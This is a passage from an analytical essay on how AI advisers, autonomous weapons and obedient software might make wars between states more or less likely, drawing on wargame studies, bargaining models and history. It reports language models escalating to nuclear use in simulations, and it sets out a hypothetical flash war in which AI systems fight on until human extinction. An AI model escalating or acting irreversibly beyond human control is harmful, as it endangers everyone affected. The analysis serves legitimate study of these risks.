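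Earlier studies used models that are now obsolete. In a 2024 study summarised by Stanford HAI, Rivera and colleagues had models run imaginary countries and told them that their actions would have real consequences. Most models escalated, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts, who played the Taiwan Strait game in 48 teams. Players could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

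Some of the differences pointed away from war. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon find targets. But the models were poor imitations of people. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and the simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with one another.

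Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through war games, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that war games played by AI models reveal little about human leaders. Analysts use war games to learn how people reason under pressure, so a game without people can only teach them about the models. The models' training data includes a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public documents would not reflect those doubts.

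The experiments are more relevant to the advice leaders might receive. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that strategists already use such systems as advisers. For these strategists, the most useful finding may be how GPT-5.2 behaved under a deadline, because a government that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

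### Whether any leader would delegate a launch

Singer thinks the attention these studies get is misplaced, because he expects leaders to keep the launch decision for themselves. There are technical obstacles to delegating it, such as how easily an enemy might manipulate a system's data, but his main argument is political. Leaders are confident people who would not even follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. An elected leader who proposed delegating a launch would face public outrage, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

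Singer also sees little military need for AI in nuclear decisions. AI is useful for finding thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, but nuclear weapons mostly have large targets that planners chose long ago. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This is limited evidence, because an army is unlikely to advertise such a project.

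History mostly supports Singer, but leaders have shared the decision when they feared dying before they could make it. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The Soviet Union later automated the transfer of that power. Once switched on in a crisis, its Perimeter system would let a few officers in a bunker launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command. Its designers considered a fully automatic version, but by most accounts the Soviet leadership chose to keep people in the system. Both governments delegated to other people, which suggests that AI is more likely to take over the steps before a launch order than the order itself.

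Singer argues that AI nevertheless makes people more likely to choose war, in three ways. The first is through arms races. Germany built 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 while Britain built 29, yet the German navy remained a threat throughout the First World War. Today China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. But Singer doubts that any leader would feel safe with those proportions of a rival's AI capability, 16 per cent or even 59 per cent, because people see AI as a contest with a single winner.

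The second is miscalculation. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and Singer thinks these mistakes contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. A supposed gap in AI would be harder to disprove. The third is that weapons such as boost-glide missiles leave less time to decide. Kennedy's advisers proposed some of their most dangerous ideas in the first days of the Cuban crisis and dropped them after further discussion. A warning of a few minutes would not leave time for that discussion.

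### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress took a similar position soon afterwards in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which calls for a human in the loop. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some such commitment, all except North Korea and Israel.

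Singer thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would have considered the alternative. Scharre values their statement more and would like the other nuclear powers to join it, but he doubts anyone could check compliance. Inspectors can count missile silos, but this promise concerns software and procedures that no government would show to a rival.

The promise may hold anyway, because a government has its own reasons to keep it. The navy in the earlier example automated because it expected accidents to do less harm than falling behind. An accidental nuclear launch would do so much harm that a government should refuse to automate even if it were certain its rival had. Scharre compares this to the United States giving up biological weapons even though other countries may secretly be working on them.

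These commitments cover only the last decision. They don't stop a navy from automating its responses at sea, or an army from letting software choose which launchers to bomb. Scharre says that American officers often talk of keeping a human in the loop but that official policy doesn't require it for weapons in general. By the time a president has to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, machines may already have fought several rounds of a conventional war and produced most of the reports the president reads.

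People can also follow vague orders in a way that software may not. Scharre's example is an order to troops to defend themselves but not start a war. An officer can work out roughly what that means as the situation changes, but only if the fighting leaves enough time. Petrov could telephone the radar operators, wait for their answer and report that the system was wrong. An officer with a single screen and 20 seconds to approve its recommendation would also count as a human in the loop, but would have little time to check whether it was right.

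## Leaders who gain from war and the politics around them

In Fearon's bargaining model, a state is like one person who decides whether to fight and then suffers the losses. Real leaders usually lose much less than their countries do. Soldiers die and taxpayers lose money, while the leader may come out more popular or more powerful. In April 1982 Argentina's military rulers, who faced an economic crisis and large protests, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, and crowds in Buenos Aires cheered them. Historians disagree about how much the troubles at home explain the invasion. Argentina surrendered in June, and its president, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost office within days.

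*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the costs. This ratio measures how far the leader's interests differ from the country's. A leader who would receive 2 per cent of the gains and bear 1 per cent of the costs has a ratio of 2. A leader with a ratio of 1 is unbiased, and a democratic leader who expects to lose office after a defeat may have a ratio below 1.

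In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. The war would destroy 10 per cent of each country's wealth, and the winner would take 40 per cent of the loser's. Each country would therefore expect to gain 20 and lose 30. An unbiased leader would not attack, but a leader with a bias above 1.5 would. If only one leader is biased, the other country may be able to buy peace. A leader with a bias of 3 would accept a payment of 10, which is exactly the other country's expected net loss from war. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent war.

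When neither leader is biased and both can keep their promises, some payment always prevents war. Jackson and Morelli suggest this is one reason democracies rarely fight each other, if their leaders tend to be less biased than dictators. But voters may do better with a biased leader, because a hawk can extract payments from other countries. This can lead to war if circumstances change after they have chosen one. If the winner would take 60 per cent of the loser's wealth instead of 40, the leader with a bias of 3 demands about 17, the other country still offers no more than 10, and they fight. Rapid progress in AI would make such surprises more likely. In *A model of conflict and leadership* (2022), democracies can also be hawkish because politicians take a harder line than is good for voters in order to win re-election.

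### A private gain in the bargaining example

In the earlier example of two evenly matched countries, where war cost each of them 0.1, both preferred any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. Now suppose that A's leader personally feels only 0.02 of that cost and gains 0.15 from the fighting itself, perhaps through emergency powers. War is then worth this much to the leader:

0.5 − 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.63

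B will concede at most 0.6, so there is no deal, even though A's citizens would prefer any share above 0.4 to war. The leader has made no mistake, so an accurate adviser who served only the leader's interests would have nothing to correct.

A lower cost of war would not be enough to cause this. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) models the value of war to a leader as p − λc, where c is the country's cost and λ is the fraction of it that the leader feels. Here λ is 0.2, so without the private gain the leader would demand 0.48, and any share from there to 0.6 would still prevent war. Even a leader who felt none of the cost would demand only 0.5. The range closes only if the private gain exceeds the combined cost to the leader and B. That total is 0.2 for a leader who feels the full cost of war and 0.12 for this one, so a smaller private gain can close the range when the leader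 feels less of the cost.

The gain also has to come from fighting. If a leader could become just as popular by winning concessions at a conference, that popularity would be no reason to prefer war.

### Fighting with fewer soldiers

Obedient AI could replace soldiers with machines. Voters dislike losing soldiers, so a war fought with drones might do a leader less political harm.

Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested how the means and purpose of an attack affect public support for it. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans online, and each read one of 12 versions of a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The versions varied whether the attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and whether it aimed to fight terrorists, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, stop mass killings, or save a government from violent overthrow.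 People supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for every purpose, and more than strikes by piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings.

Using drones instead of ground troops changed support for war only slightly, by about as much as the average difference between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

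Even this small effect may come partly from what people assume about the conflict. Leaders often choose drones because a place is too dangerous for troops, so people who read about a drone strike may picture a different conflict from people who read about a ground attack. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) repeated the test in three experiments, but led participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support for drones and ground troops no longer differed.

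Both studies concern limited attacks by the United States, not long wars in which casualties mount. Walsh and Schulzke point out that making drones more autonomous would not save many more American lives, because drone pilots already sit far from the battlefield. But AI could also replace people who are still in danger, such as infantry and ships' crews. In a war over Taiwan, an American president would have to consider the risk to aircraft carriers, each with some 5,000 people on board. A fleet with few sailors would remove much of that worry, but it would not protect American cities.

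### When a rival destroys a machine

Putting fewer people in danger could also make a crisis easier to end. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave 28 people with military experience 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that they had lost a drone, and three that they had lost a plane and its crew of four.

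All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. One drone team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams proposing strikes were the three that had lost a crew.

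Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a piloted aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. All the participants in the wargame planned for the American side against an imaginary enemy that could not respond to their actions, so the results are only suggestive.

Some real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But leaders can show restraint even after losing people. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States sent a large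 force to the region but did not attack.

The same restraint may encourage more incidents. Leaders send drones to places where they would not risk a pilot, and Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that rivals may be more willing to shoot them down. Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) concludes that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to grow. The total risk depends on both the number of incidents and the chance that each one escalates. If a country has ten incidents a year with piloted aircraft, and each has a 2 per cent chance of starting serious fighting, the yearly risk is about 18 per cent. If drones cut the chance per incident to 0.5 per cent, the yearly risk is lower unless there are more than about 40 incidents a year.

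The finding may not apply to an army made up mostly of machines. Lin-Greenberg expects a harsher response if repeated losses weaken a country's ability to fight. A government can ignore the loss of one Predator much more easily than the loss of several hundred drones it needed to defend a coast. Lin-Greenberg also told MIT News, in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that it is still unclear what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

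### Officers who refuse

A leader who wants to attack needs other people to carry out the order, and some of them may refuse. In June 1999, at the end of the Kosovo war, Russian troops reached Pristina airport before NATO troops did. The American general Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, ordered the British general Mike Jackson to block the runways. Jackson refused, reportedly telling Clark he would not start the Third World War for him, and London supported Jackson. Nobody knows whether the Russians would have fought, but Jackson's refusal gave the governments time to negotiate.

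If an order to attack has to pass through five people, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of stopping it, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.41

If obedient software replaces four of them, the chance falls to 10 per cent. The software could have this effect without firing any weapons, by drafting the plans, moving the supplies and writing the legal justification. Many officials now do this work, which gives them a chance to object, stall or warn a newspaper.

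The true rate of refusal is probably lower than these figures. Armies train soldiers to obey, and a leader can replace anyone who refuses. General Ludwig Beck, chief of the German army's general staff, resigned in 1938 over Hitler's plan to attack Czechoslovakia, and Hitler appointed a successor.

Subordinates can also risk wars that their leaders don't want. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American plane without permission from Moscow, and the United States nearly bombed Soviet air defences in response. In 1931 Japanese officers staged an explosion on a railway in Manchuria and used it as an excuse to conquer the region without their government's approval. Obedient machines would not have done either of these things. They would make a country's behaviour depend more on its leader, which is safer under a cautious leader and more dangerous under a reckless one.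 This control seems to appeal to China's leaders, who, according to Singer, want to steer military operations from Beijing using machines that follow their orders.

### Rulers who answer to nobody

Political scientists have better evidence about leaders whom nobody can remove. Jessica Weeks argued in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), and later in a book, that how a dictatorship behaves depends on whether other members of the regime can punish the leader for a failed war.

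*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016) discusses a book's finding that civilian dictatorships in which party officials can remove the leader start military disputes about as often as democracies and win about as often. Dictators who face no such check start significantly more disputes than democracies do, and are more likely to lose their wars and to stay in power afterwards. Military juntas also start more disputes than democracies or civilian dictatorships with removable leaders, although junta leaders are not safe from removal either.

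Other studies also link personal dictatorship to international conflict. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2014) finds that revolutions ending in personal dictatorship lead to more international conflict than those ending in another form of government. *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* counts who started 38 conflicts between 1946 and 2007, and ranks personal dictatorships ahead of military rule.

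AI could free a leader from depending on his party. A ruler now needs officials to watch the public, police to break up protests, and soldiers who will stand by him in a crisis, and each group can withdraw its support. If software did much of their work, they would have less bargaining power.

In the bargaining example, suppose that defeat would remove A's leader from office, which he counts as a loss of 0.3. With an even chance of defeat, this lowers the value of war to him by 0.15, so he demands 0.48 instead of 0.63, and a deal is possible again. If AI lets him survive any defeat, he demands 0.63 again. But a ruler that secure may not need the popularity or emergency powers that a war would bring. If his private gain of 0.15 disappears too, his demand falls back to 0.48. Secure rulers are therefore more dangerous only if they want something else from war, such as territory or glory.

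The historical record can't fully settle this, because violent and ambitious people may be more likely than others to become personal dictators. If so, their character explains some of the wars, and AI that protected a cautious leader might not make him aggressive. In the roundtable, Alex Weisiger suggests that Communist ideology might explain some of Weeks's findings. Alexander Downes objects that the categories leave out civilian leaders who depend on a powerful army, as in Germany before 1914 and imperial Japan. In those countries, the people who could threaten the leader wanted a more aggressive policy, so a more secure leader might have made war less likely.

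China is the most important case. Weeks generally classes it after 1976 as a regime in which officials can hold the leader to account. In 2016 Dan Reiter concluded from this that China was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. In 2018 China abolished the limit on presidential terms, and Xi Jinping has since begun a third term. Power had therefore become more personal before AI could have contributed much. Martin expects AI to make some governments a little more authoritarian, and thinks this is more likely than a new totalitarian state.

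### Agencies and companies that gain from fear

A leader with no private interest in war may still depend on people who gain from making a rival look dangerous. The American bomber and missile gaps of the 1950s are the best-known precedents. In 1955 Soviet pilots reportedly flew the same few bombers past foreign observers in Moscow several times, and American estimates of the fleet rose sharply. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers, was especially alarmed. American spy planes later showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer bombers than estimated.

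The missile gap followed a similar course. The Air Force gave high estimates of Soviet long-range missiles, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was even smaller, and the United States was well ahead.

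Nobody had to lie for this to happen. When evidence is thin, analysts can sincerely prefer the reading that suits their employer. A leader who knows this can discount what they say, but then loses some of the value of a true warning. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has made a dangerous breakthrough, and that an agency always reports a real one but also reports 60 per cent of false ones. A leader who trusts the agency completely will treat its report as proof. One who understands its habits will raise the estimate only to

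0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.29

Technology companies now have a similar interest, because those that sell AI to the armed forces benefit when officials think China is catching up. Erskine and Miller describe how quickly American AI companies turned to military work. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed to supply models for American defence and national security. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. That June the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels.

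These interests differ between companies. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and has argued against strict export controls, so it gains when officials see China as a customer. Companies may also believe their own warnings, and the warnings may be right.

An agency can gain from fear of war without gaining from war itself. The Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles, which it could get in peacetime. The supposed bomber and missile gaps are therefore better evidence that institutions can contribute to an arms race than that they can start a war. But a leader looking for a reason to attack can use an exaggerated estimate, as the Bush administration used the faulty intelligence on Iraq.

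### What the 2026 war with Iran can tell us

The 2026 war with Iran offers a limited test, because American forces used AI heavily. The Decoder cites reports that this was the first war in which they used it on a large scale to select targets. Anthropic's Claude model, used in the Maven system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Erskine and Miller distinguish AI on the battlefield from AI in the "war-room", where leaders decide whether to fight. A list of targets is evidence only of battlefield use. Evidence of war-room use would be a record of officials asking a system whether to attack, or arguing that AI would make the war quick and cheap. The accounts by Singer and The Decoder contain no such record. Singer writes that nobody has linked the decision to go to war to the dangers that most researchers on AI and war study.

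This is weak evidence that AI had no influence. Governments keep such discussions secret, and historians may have to wait decades for the records. A president might also have expected an easy war partly because of AI and never said so. But the United States could fight at little risk to its own people without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat.

The war is even weaker evidence of how leaders would behave towards another great power. Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not destroy American cities, so an American president could order an attack and leave nearly all the costs to other people. In a war between nuclear powers, a leader might die or survive to govern ruins. If nuclear war costs each side 0.9, as in the earlier example, B would rather give up the whole prize than fight. If A's leader felt the full cost, he would reject that offer only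 if his private gain from fighting were above 1.4, which is more than the prize is worth. Even if he felt only 0.02 of the cost, perhaps because a very good bunker protected him, he would need a private gain above 0.52.

The prospect of private gain from war is more dangerous if a leader expects the fighting to stay limited. In 1982, Galtieri's government in Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands even though Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina didn't. It expected Britain to protest and then accept the loss of the distant islands.

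## Whether good AI advice would prevent war

The strongest objection to the idea that obedient AI could help cause a war is that a benign and capable AI would predict when a policy would end in disaster and warn its owner, who would want to know. Galtieri's government, for example, might have left the Falklands alone if a reliable adviser had told it that Britain would send a fleet. On this view, two governments with such advisers could fight only if at least one leader went ahead despite the warning.

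In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman uses COVID-19 to show how much trustworthy AI advisers might achieve. In late 2019 they could have recommended stopping travel out of Wuhan, which might have contained the virus. Officials who ignored a clear warning from such a source would have ended their own careers. The advisers' plan for President Trump to win re-election would have included spending much more on vaccines. This advice would have appealed to leaders' own ambitions, so they would not have needed to be wiser or kinder to follow it.

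But a dispute between two states, unlike a virus, involves bargaining. Each leader's best move depends on what the rival will do, and that move may carry a real risk of war. In the earlier example of a possible secret weapon, an accurate adviser recommended a low offer despite a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to fighting.

### The flash war argument

Forum users debated this objection in the comments on Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch imagines two countries that each use AI to watch the other's weapons and set it to retaliate with everything they have if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people watch the screens but have public orders to retaliate, and a malfunction has the same result. Critch sees the underlying problem as each country deterring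 a huge threat with another huge threat, whether people or AI carry out the steps. The post compares such processes to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and that person soon catches up.

One more optimistic commenter argued that most of the danger would disappear if AI systems tried to help their users and didn't lie to them. The commenter thought the United States and China might still wreck the world by "knowingly taking gargantuan risks", but probably wouldn't.

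A sceptic replied with a version of the flash war in which nobody takes such a risk knowingly. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI because they wrongly think it is extremely good at them. The systems are honest but not very good, and they commit themselves to retaliating at the slightest provocation. They tell their leaders this and sincerely advise that it is the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe. When something triggers the commitments, the leaders don't step in, either because the fighting moves too fast or because they decide that the machines are still their best hope. The machines fight on until humans are extinct or society has collapsed beyond recovery, partly because neither system can tell how determined the other side is.

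The optimist doubted that leaders would hand over so much, irreversibly, to systems that bad. An AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should not be awful at forecasting the risk of using them. Bargaining might still fail, but the failure shouldn't come as a surprise, because the AI should be giving calibrated forecasts. (A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the events it gives a 10 per cent chance actually happen.)

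The optimist is probably right that few leaders would formally hand over a nuclear decision, for the reasons Singer gives. But they could lose control of the earlier decisions without choosing to. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that commanders under time pressure may defer more and more to a machine's judgement, until the machine is in effect deciding. The sceptic also suggested that leaders who had seen AI outperform people in many fields might assume it was better at this too, and that competition might discourage them from checking.

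A government would find it very hard to check an AI system's estimate of the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that a serious crisis between great powers carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, but the system puts it at 0.1 per cent. The chance of getting through 20 such crises without a nuclear war is about 82 per cent if the true risk is 1 per cent and 98 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so 20 crises without one would be very weak evidence about which figure was right. The government would need about 300 in a row to be reasonably sure that the risk was below 1 per cent. A system could have an excellent record of forecasting elections, trade talks and small wars and still be badly wrong about the risk of nuclear war.

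Fighting this fast is plausible in cyberspace but less so with ships and missiles, which still take minutes or hours to arrive. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that people can halt an escalation between machines only if they can halt it on all sides. If one government orders a pause while its rival's systems keep firing, it may lose more ships, and the rival's software could misinterpret the sudden change and make matters worse.

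The end of the sceptic's story is the hardest part to believe. A leader who had just lost a fleet would have good reason to stop trusting a system that had ruled out catastrophe. The sceptic answered that leaders might still think the AI could fight the war better than they could. That belief might keep a conventional war going for some days, but it does not explain well why they would fight to extinction, unless the first exchange was already nuclear.

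The story also depends on AI that is benign but inaccurate. Accurate advisers would have told both governments how dangerous the hair-trigger commitments were. War would then happen only if leaders accepted that danger, as the optimist said.

### Leaders who hear the warning and go ahead

Japan's leaders had such a warning in 1941. That summer the Total War Research Institute, a government body set up the year before, had a group of promising young officials, officers and businessmen play cabinet ministers in a simulated war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would lose a long war and that the Soviet Union would eventually join the war against it. In late August they presented their findings to the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, and the army minister, Hideki Tojo. By some accounts Tojo replied that wars don't go according to plan, and that nobody had expected Japan to beat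 Russia in 1904. Tojo became prime minister in October, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

An AI that had made accurate forecasts for years would have been harder to dismiss than a group of trainees. But Japan's leaders already knew that American industry was far larger than their own. They went to war mainly because they thought the alternative, giving up their conquests in China under American pressure, was worse. Better forecasts might have changed their minds about how long the Americans would fight without weakening their desire to keep those conquests.

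A race can push more cautious leaders in the same direction. Under *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a commenter described how a project might keep accepting more danger. Somebody estimates the risk, and somebody else answers that they will have to take 5 per cent more to keep up with the other side. The commenter was writing about losing control of AI, but military risks could build up in the same way. Suppose two governments each take ten such steps, and each step has an independent 5 per cent chance of starting a war. The total risk is

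1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

Even if every AI forecast were correct, each government might still escalate because it expected the other to do so anyway. Warnings would therefore help only if the two governments could agree to stop.

Critch described a similar case in which a company's chief executive is an AI. The board finds that regular meetings with the AI slow the company down, so it tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead because competing companies have done the same. All the boards would prefer that every company slow down.

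A leader may also hear a correct warning without taking in what it means. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. One of these blind spots is psychic numbing, the tendency to feel little more about a million deaths than about a few, so a correct forecast of 80 million deaths might affect a president less than photographs of one drowned crew.

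Making reports more accurate wouldn't solve the problem of volume either. If 200 reports arrive in ten minutes, the president has three seconds for each. A good AI adviser would pick out the few that mattered, but the president would then rely on its judgement about what to leave out.

### What accurate advice changes

An accurate adviser would help with every route to war discussed so far, though much less with some than with others:

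| Route to war | What an accurate adviser corrects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | Most errors and fakes | Public anger over a forged video |
| Mutual optimism | Bad reasoning and flattery | Facts that each side hides |
| Preventive war | Exaggerated fears of a rival's rise | Real shifts in power, and promises nobody can enforce |
| Arms racing | Ignorance of how a programme looks from abroad | Doubt about what a rival's next leader will want |
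| Fear of a surprise attack | False beliefs about what a strike could achieve | Any real advantage in striking first |
| Lack of time | Slow analysis | Standing orders that machines carry out before anyone reconsiders |
| Leaders' private gains | Wars that a leader wrongly expects to profit from | Wars that really would profit the leader |

Advice works best when the two governments disagree about facts that both could learn, which is why Kreps, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, is hopeful about shared forecasts. If AI openly made A stronger, accurate advice would show this to both governments, and B would probably concede what it had to, provided it didn't expect A to demand more later.

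But accurate advice could make a preventive war more likely. In the earlier example from Fearon's model, B had an even chance of winning a war and was about to fall to 0.1. Fighting at once was worth 4.5 to B, while peace was worth at most 1.45. If B's chance of winning stayed at 0.5, peace would be worth up to 5.05. Let q be B's estimate of the chance that the fall is coming. B attacks if

5.05(1 − q) + 1.45q < 4.5, which means q > 0.15

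The doubtful government in the earlier discussion of preventive attack, which put the chance at one in eight, would keep the peace. If an accurate adviser persuaded it that the real chance was one in two, it would attack. Disbelief about superintelligence may be preventing war now, and good advice would remove that disbelief if it were mistaken. Good advice would also calm a government whose fears were exaggerated, so its overall effect depends on how much AI really shifts power.

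Whom an AI adviser serves matters as much as how accurate it is. In the discussion under *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, one reader worried that a national leader would want an AI aligned with the leader's own values, which could entrench the leader's biases and lead the AI to recommend "rational decisions based on irrational premises". For example, if a leader wanted glory above all else, the AI would give good advice on how to win it.

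The essay expresses hope that AI could also strengthen democratic accountability by helping citizens demand better oversight of their leaders. The reader doubted this, because leaders usually have more money and better connections than the public and could use AI to steer public opinion. In a democracy, though, opposition parties and newspapers would also have good AI advisers, and leaders would find it harder to convince people that a war would be cheap and quick if anyone could ask an AI for an honest estimate.

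### Why two accurate advisers can disagree

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, ask why highly capable and rational AI systems might still enter a conflict when another outcome would be better for all of them. They argue that capability alone may not prevent this. Their paper is about AI systems that act for themselves, but the same problem would arise between governments that take their systems' advice.

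Take the secret weapon again. A has it, and A's adviser correctly puts A's chance of winning at 0.7. B's adviser sees only a 10 per cent chance that the weapon exists, so its estimate of A's chance is

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.43

Each adviser's estimate is the best possible given its evidence. But the estimates differ by 0.27, which is more than the 0.2 that the two sides would lose in total by fighting, so there is no split that both sides expect to be better than war.

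The two advisers could close the information gap by sharing what they know, but each works for one government, and A would gain by bluffing if it were unarmed. B therefore has to discount what A's AI tells it, just as it discounts A's own announcements.

If A's AI were unable to lie to anyone, B could ask it whether A was armed. An armed A would be happy to let it answer, so B could take silence to mean that A was unarmed. For this to work, B would need to know that it was talking to the honest system and that A had not altered it or given it false files. B could also infer much less from silence if an armed A had its own reason for secrecy, such as the risk that B would build a defence once it knew about the weapon.

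### Shared mediators

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests developing "mutually trusted artificial judges" that would let rivals make agreements they could not otherwise make. *How AI Is Changing War and Peace* (Williams, 2026) lists more modest, current uses of AI in peacemaking: forecasting crises, monitoring ceasefires, and helping with scenario planning and consultations in peace talks. A government can use AI in these ways without revealing its most valuable secrets to it.

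A true mediator would need those secrets. Suppose A lets a shared AI inspect the weapon, and the AI tells B only whether it exists, not how it works. B then offers 0.6 if A is armed and 0.3 if it isn't, and A accepts either way. On average B now keeps

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.67

Without a mediator, B's best offer was worth 0.65 and carried a 10 per cent chance of war. An armed A gets 0.6 either way, so B might offer slightly more to give A a reason to take part.

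The mediator has to be hard to fool, because an unarmed A would try to pass off a fake weapon as real. If fakes succeed more than about 7 per cent of the time, a report that A is armed leaves B less than 60 per cent sure that the weapon is real. B then does better to keep making the low offer whatever the mediator reports, and the risk of war returns to 10 per cent.

B would also have to be confident that A had not tampered with the mediator, and A would have to be confident that the mediator would not leak the weapon's design. The two governments might build the system together from code and training data that both had checked, run it on hardware that neither controlled alone, and erase its memory after each inspection. Each would still worry that the other's engineers had hidden something in it. The country with less skilled engineers would be especially suspicious, because the other would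 have a better chance of hiding something.

A mediator might also reduce the fear of a surprise attack. Suppose a leader sees a 30 per cent chance that the enemy is about to strike, and a shared system with access to the enemy's forces would detect 90 per cent of such preparations. If the system reports nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, well below the 20 or 40 per cent at which the leader in the earlier examples struck first, even though the advantage of striking first is unchanged. But a system with this much access would also hold data on where the missiles were, and a leak could make a surprise attack easier.

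### Promises that machines check

To prevent a preventive war, AI would have to make a long-term promise believable. Return to the declining state B, and suppose that A promises it a share s of the prize every year under a treaty monitored by AI. Each year after the first there is a chance f that the treaty collapses, and from then on B gets only 0.05 a year, worth 0.5 in total. Let V be the value of the treaty to B:

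V = s + 0.9[(1 − f)V + 0.5f]

which gives

V = (s + 0.45f)/(0.1 + 0.9f)

B prefers the treaty to fighting if V is more than 4.5. If the treaty splits the prize evenly, the yearly risk f has to stay below about 1.4 per cent. If A gives B the whole prize for as long as the treaty lasts, B can tolerate a yearly risk of about 15 per cent. An imperfect treaty could therefore prevent a war, but one that splits the prize evenly would need to be far more dependable than most agreements between rivals.

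Monitoring alone may not make the treaty that dependable. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that advanced AI could be so hard to detect that nobody could enforce a pact against using it, whereas limits on nuclear weapons partly work because other countries can see missile tests. An AI inspector inside the data centres might solve that problem, as long as none were hidden. But if it caught A cheating several years into the treaty, B would by then be too weak to act on the proof.

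The treaty would therefore need a means of enforcement, such as chips that stop working unless both governments keep renewing their permission. This would let B shut down A's most valuable industry, and A would want the same power over B's chips. Either government might use that power to extract concessions in an unrelated dispute. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* also warns that national pride could block agreements in which countries give up some sovereignty to an international body.

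AI might help design better arrangements than these. One of Critch's critics argued that governments could ask obedient AI systems to invent ways to cooperate, so people would not have to work everything out beforehand. This hope is reasonable, but the help may come too late. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* predicts that the risk of war will rise before AI tools for cooperation are good and trusted enough to reduce it, and recommends developing these tools faster to shorten the dangerous period.

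### RAND's case against an AI war

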